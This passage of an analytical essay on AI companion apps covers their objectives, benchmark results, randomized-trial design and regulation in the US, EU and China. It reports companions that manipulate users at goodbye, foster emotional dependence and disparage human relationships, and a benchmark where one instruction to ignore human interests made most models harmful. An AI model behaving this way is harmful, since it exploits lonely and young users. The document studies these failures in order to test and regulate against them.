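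Children need a firmer rule than adults do, and some companies have not had one. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that xAI released a flirtatious, sexually explicit character in an app rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Kuyda herself thinks the industry should not offer companions to children until it knows it is doing a good job with adults, according to Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*. There is a case for stricter defaults even without proof that companions harm most teenagers, because a 14-year-old's later approval is weaker evidence of a good outcome than an adult's. The companion may have helped to form the tastes by which the teenager judges it.

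Gupta and colleagues suggest that companions encourage users to socialize offline after emotionally intense conversations, but did not test whether this works. The UBC trial showed that texting another student reduced loneliness, which is evidence for human contact rather than for reminders to seek it. Practical help seems more promising than general advice. The companion could help the man choose a café or write to a friend he has neglected, and drop the subject if he isn't interested. Someone with nobody to write to needs an introduction, such as to a volunteer who makes regular calls. Until such help exists, the companion should keep talking to them without making them feel they have failed.

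Companies also need a plan for when a companion changes or disappears. Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that users missed GPT-4o so much after OpenAI launched GPT-5 that the company quickly brought it back. Advance notice, a copy of past conversations and a period when both the old and new versions are available are sensible precautions, though their effects on grief remain untested.

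Some users will want to leave while the product still exists. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that died if neglected. These deaths distressed many children, but some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away. Knox and colleagues suggest that a similarly happy ending might make it easier to stop using a companion. An app could offer one as an openly fictional last scene, but if a user believes the companion is conscious, the app should not tell them it has gone to live somewhere else.

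### Whether this lets a company decide how people live

The strongest objection is that this gives a company power over how people live. Even if users write their own goals, the company chooses when to ask for them, what the companion brings up at 11 p.m. and what counts as manipulation. Small choices like these could affect how users spend millions of evenings. Kuyda believes that industry standards, rather than lawmakers, should guide how AI therapy apps develop, according to MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*. That would leave many such choices with the companies that profit from them.

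According to an essay in Lawfare, the emphasis on individual autonomy and wellbeing in Claude's constitution reflects the values of rich Western democracies. A man whose parents have arranged for him to meet a prospective spouse tomorrow may see the meeting as a duty to them rather than a goal of his own. If his companion asks only what he wants, it is already favouring individual autonomy over that duty.

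One reply is that a company cannot avoid influencing its users. If it optimizes for minutes of use, it also shapes how the man spends tomorrow evening, without asking him. A target based on his goals and later judgement at least gives him a way to object, and he can write that pleasing his parents matters to him. The limits on manipulation apply to the company's product, so he can still cancel the date and talk until 3 a.m.

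This reply works less well for Kuyda's proposal. A man who is happier with an AI partner than he ever was with people would score badly on close relationships, and an app that optimized flourishing might keep trying to change his mind. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions within set limits. It argues that if the models obeyed people only when OpenAI thought it good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

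Wimmer and colleagues want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would give critics a standard the company did not write. But human rights law is too general to settle how warm a companion's farewell should be or whether it should mention a date twice, so companies would still make many of the decisions.

They can reduce the problem by publishing their defaults and letting adults change them. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its defaults would not work for all users and contexts. Elgan's complaint is the opposite of the one about paternalism. He argues that OpenAI gives teenagers protections that it withholds from adults because the harms are profitable. Making these protections optional for adults would partly address both complaints. A woman who wants a chatbot that never claims to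 care about her could choose one, and the man with the date could set his to close at eleven.

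## Testing a companion against its objective, and the rules that apply

A company that has chosen an objective for its companion still has to test whether the companion serves it. Scripted conversations should come first, because they can reveal begging or flattery before any user sees it. They can't show how the companion affects users' lives, so the company also needs randomized tests lasting months or years.

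### Scripted conversations before release

Testers write a user's messages in advance, or have another AI play the user, and then judge the companion's replies. To test the case of the man who wants to cancel his date, they could send his message twice, once from a user whose stated goal is to find a girlfriend and once from a user who only wants company after work. If the replies are identical, the companion isn't adjusting them to its users' goals.

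Showing that a companion rarely manipulates users takes many tests. If it gives no manipulative replies to n goodbyes, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of manipulation is below about 3/n. Flourish, the wellness app in the farewell audit, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, so its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is one of several published benchmarks that score companion behaviour. It uses 53 Reddit posts to identify 31 ways people treat a chatbot as a companion, such as naming it or preferring it to people. Language models wrote 368 messages showing these behaviours. Another model rated whether each reply reinforced companionship, for instance by claiming feelings, or kept a boundary, for instance by suggesting human support. All four chatbots tested reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries. Google's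 Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least.

Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship. But it and Gemma-3 kept the fewest boundaries when users mentioned grief, loneliness or depression. Kaffee and colleagues find it most worrying that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Their judgment may be too harsh, since a grieving person may need sympathy more than a reminder that they are talking to software.

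INTIMA also evaluates single replies, and one model rated them. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the test with three judges. They each gave a different rating in under 2% of cases, but that figure excludes cases where two agreed and the third did not.

Building Humane Technology's HumaneBench tests how easily a chatbot's good behaviour breaks down. It put 800 prompts to 15 models, on subjects including unhealthy attachment (Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*). The models behaved acceptably by default, and their scores rose by an average of 17% when the prompt told them to act humanely (HumaneBench's *Can AI Be Humane?*). But a simple instruction to ignore human interests made 67% of them harmful. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well under pressure (ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*).

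A good score for a general model is weak evidence about a companion app built on it, so companies should test the finished product with its persona, memory and notifications switched on.

### What newer benchmarks found

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest benchmark and covers newer models and longer conversations. An AI played teenagers and adults in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten models. The models showed the helpful behaviours being tested 68.7% of the time, but avoided the harmful ones only 53.1% of the time.

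The models did worse on tests about emotional dependence, avoiding harmful behaviour in 35% of conversations. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 60%. Models avoided pet names in 13% of conversations and avoided inviting further contact in 1.7%. The last test may be too strict, since a friendly offer to hear how an interview went could fail it.

One simulated user complained that her sister had answered her worries about work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed it, it called itself a more responsive outlet than "a flawed human conversation". A test that stopped after one reply would have missed this change.

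Models scored slightly better overall with teenagers than with adults, but worse on some tests of dependence. In one, models had to give emotional support without encouraging dependence, for example by claiming personal affection. They succeeded 20 percentage points less often with teenagers than with adults.

The simulated users had instructions to keep pushing, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. Experts who reviewed a sample judged that 71% of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Outside experts agreed with the AI judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed, so the scores describe fairly reliably what the models did under pressure.

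A companion can also fail by being warm but not useful. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models in 20-turn conversations, in Chinese and English, with 500 simulated people. Each person revealed their secrets only if the companion earned their trust, and withdrew if it lectured or rushed them. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. Telling her that she and her fiancé will be so happy sounds loving, but it makes her stop confiding in the companion, whereas she reveals more if it recognizes her fear of losing control over her life.

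The most common failure was offering warmth in place of real support. Even the best models were weakest at helping people manage emotions and at challenging them tactfully. The three models built for role-play finished near the bottom. GPT-4o, which users missed so much that OpenAI brought it back, came second from last in both languages. Either its users valued something this benchmark doesn't measure, or people can become very attached to a companion that supports them poorly.

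None of this shows what happens to users later. Liu and colleagues say they have not checked their scores against results in real use, and *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a benchmark based on attachment theory, acknowledges that its measures don't address long-term dependence. Benchmarks are better suited to rejecting bad versions of a companion than to showing that the remaining ones are good for people.

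After release, companies could also scan conversations for signs of trouble, but the tools are still weak. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested language models as detectors of overreliance. One combination of three models found only four of nine true cases of distress after a conflict, with no false alarms. The best single model found seven, with two false alarms. Nine cases are too few to establish how accurate either method is.

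### Randomized tests with delayed outcomes

A version that passes the scripted tests can go into an A/B test with new users. Before they start, the company should ask them what their goals are, how lonely they are, whether they have a partner and how many people they saw that week, then ask again after one month, six months and a year.

Comparing two versions of a companion shows which is better, but not whether either is better than having none. To learn that, the company needs a third group that waits for access. Some people in that group will download a rival app, which makes any effect harder to detect.

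Time diaries are too much work to ask of everyone, but a sample is enough to detect a moderate loss of human contact. Suppose the time people spend socializing has a standard deviation of 75 minutes across diary days. Detecting a fall of 6 minutes a day, the lower estimate for half an hour of companion use, would take one diary from each of about 2,450 people for each version of the companion.

The company must also survey people who quit, by email or phone since they have deleted the app, and count them in the group to which it first assigned them.

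The company should report results for heavy and isolated users separately, because an average can hide harm to a minority. If 90% of users become less lonely by 0.05 SD and the most isolated 10% become lonelier by 0.3 SD, the average improves slightly. The company should define these groups by what people did before the test. If it compared people who became heavy users during the test, a version that turned contented light users into heavy ones would appear to make heavy users happier.

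### How many people a test needs

Finding a partner is much harder to study than loneliness because it happens to few people in any one year. To compare two groups in which the shares finding a partner are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is about:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 in the formula corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference and a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. Suppose 10% of single people normally find a partner within a year, and using a companion lowers this to 8%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group.

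That assumes everyone in one group uses a companion and nobody in the other does. Outside researchers can usually only encourage people to use one, perhaps by offering a free subscription. If 30% of those encouraged do, the difference between the groups shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.6. Because the formula squares the difference, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3², or about 11, to roughly 36,000 per group. The table's figure is slightly higher because it comes from putting the new shares into the formula.

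| Test | Shares finding a partner | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One year, everyone follows their assignment | 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| Three years, everyone follows their assignment | 27% and 22% | 1,200 |
| Four weeks, everyone follows their assignment | 0.77% and 0.62% | 46,000 |
| One year, 30% of those encouraged use a companion | 10% and 9.4% | 38,000 |
| The same, but 10% of the other group use one too | 9.8% and 9.4% | 85,000 |

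Short trials measure loneliness rather than marriage because every participant has a loneliness score on day 28, while only about four in a group of 500 single people would have found a partner by then. Even if companions prevented one of those four relationships, researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. A three-year trial needs fewer participants, but more of them will drop out, and marriages take even longer.

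Companies with large apps are in the best position to run these tests. They can change a feature for tens of thousands of users at little cost, and they know what the companion said and who stopped using it. An outside researcher who recruits through advertisements has none of these advantages. But a company that dislikes the result can stop the test early or publish only the loneliness scores. Companies should therefore publish their plans before starting and let independent researchers analyse the data.

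### Signs that a test has failed

A bad companion can do well in a test if its unhappiest users stop answering, which raises the average rating without helping anyone. To check for this, testers can compare the starting loneliness of people who answered with that of people who didn't.

Another sign is that ratings rise while human contact falls. But if the diaries show that the user is only spending less time with one hostile relative, there may be nothing to fix.

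The hardest failure to notice is when a companion leads users to revise their goals. If a woman replaces "make two friends" with "feel calmer in the evenings", an app that measures progress only against her current goals will record a success. She may have learned what she wants. But if users are randomly assigned to two versions of the companion, and 30% of one group drop goals that involve other people compared with 10% of the other, the companion is the likely cause. The company should therefore report progress against both the original and the revised goals.

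### What the rules require

No company has to run such a test in the United States. American laws on companions mostly deal with disclosure, suicide and the protection of children. New York's S3008C and California's SB 243 were among the first to pass, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The table draws mainly on Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* and on *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full Chinese rules by the law firm City-Yuwa.

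| Rule | Date | Disclosure and crisis duties | Limits on design or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S3008C | Enacted by October 2025 | Remind users that they are talking to a computer; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | None of this kind |
| California SB 243 | In force January 1, 2026 | Say the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | For known minors, break reminders every three hours and safeguards against sexually explicit material |
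| China's interim measures | In force July 15, 2026 | Tell every user that they are talking to AI; intervene in a crisis and contact a guardian or emergency contact | No service may aim to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | In force January 1, 2027 | Protect users from suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation | For minors, limits on tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment |

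California's governor approved SB 243 on October 13, 2025 (California Legislature's *CA SB243* (2025)). The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it could cover a general assistant that people use for company.

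People injured by a violation can sue. From July 1, 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts (California Legislature). These duties could save lives, but they don't restrict what a companion is trained to optimize. A company could train its companion to maximize minutes of conversation with adults and still comply by disclosing that it is AI and referring suicidal users to a crisis line.

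From August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act likewise requires companion providers to disclose that their chatbots are not human, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, how they limit harm to children and teenagers, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

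### China's limit on the objective

China's measures restrict a companion's objective, for adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on April 10, 2026. An earlier draft would have prohibited designs intended to replace real-world social interaction, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The final text keeps this limit in Article 10, which bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence.

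Article 8 also bars providers from catering to users so excessively that it makes them emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. City-Yuwa's translation seems to require both harms for a violation, while Just Security says either is enough. The difference matters for someone who is dependent on a companion but still sees plenty of friends.

Other articles regulate specific features:

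- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation. This covers many of the manipulative farewells found in companion apps.
- After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users to watch the time. If it detects signs of excessive dependence, it must also remind them prominently that the replies come from AI.
- Users must be able to copy and delete their chats, and providers must give advance notice, where possible, before closing a service.
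- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services.

A provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service but, as Just Security points out, has no separate category for emotional dependence. Regulators could therefore approve a companion without learning whether its users see less of other people.

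Fines for refusing to correct a violation, or for a serious one, run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. They can reach 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators can also suspend the service, which is a greater threat to a large company.

### Whether to regulate the objective

The best argument for regulating the objective is that companies can find new tactics faster than lawmakers can ban them. For example, a rule against companions begging users to stay would miss a companion that keeps them by promising to tell them one more thing. A limit on the objective covers even tactics that nobody has thought of yet. Such a limit also protects a company that wants to give up some engagement from losing users to less scrupulous rivals.

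Disclosure can't prevent emotional dependence, because most people who love a companion already know it is AI. Just Security argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right for users of all ages, rather than wait for someone to be hurt and sue.

But a regulator can't observe an objective directly, as it can a missing warning label. It would have to hire people who can examine what the company rewards in training and how it chooses between versions, and who can understand what they find. A company could truthfully say it aims at "user satisfaction" while rewarding replies that deepen dependence. Proving that the companion had damaged people's relationships would require the same large, slow tests that companies now avoid.

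The scope of the rules is also unclear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that China's draft could cover only companions or nearly all chatbots, depending on how regulators read it. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the final text still needs better definitions and doesn't make clear which companies it regulates. They propose listing the covered services and setting separate duties for companies that supply companions directly and those that supply them indirectly.

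Such uncertainty can hurt users, as it did in China. The chatbots Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, gave ten days' notice before shutting down their user-made personas around the day the measures took effect. Some users lost characters modelled on dead relatives, or a companion they had come to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation.

The measures didn't require the shutdowns. They allow companions for adults and even encourage their use to keep older people company. The companies chose the simplest way to comply, and Doubao's owner directed users to another of its apps, built around chatting with personas. Smaller apps also kept running. The shutdowns caused real grief, but it isn't clear that they reduced dependence, since users could switch to these other apps.

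In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) argues that European rules on social media give too much weight to features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as causes of compulsive use, and too little to people's psychological and social circumstances. Mbioh would combine proportionate limits on design with earlier help for people. This suggests that making a companion app less absorbing may still leave a lonely user with nobody to see.

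A separate objection to banning AI companions that replace a spouse is that adults should be free to choose them, and this would hold even if the ban were easy to enforce. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) contrasts the American approach, which leaves the form and extent of intimacy with AI to users and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, with China's, which treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the design. A divorced man who calmly prefers an AI partner to dating has a reasonable complaint if the law forbids companies to offer him one that replaces a wife.

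Much of this objection disappears if the law limits how a company pursues its goals instead of what its users may want. The man can have his AI partner, but the company is not allowed to make him feel guilty about logging off. Testers can check for this with a few hundred scripted goodbyes, which even a small company could afford.

Rules could also require larger companies to disclose what they train and select their companions to maximize, and to publish the results of tests that measure delayed outcomes. China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users would be a workable starting point. A company of that size could find 3,200 single users for each version of its app, though not the 36,000 per group that a test based on encouragement would need.
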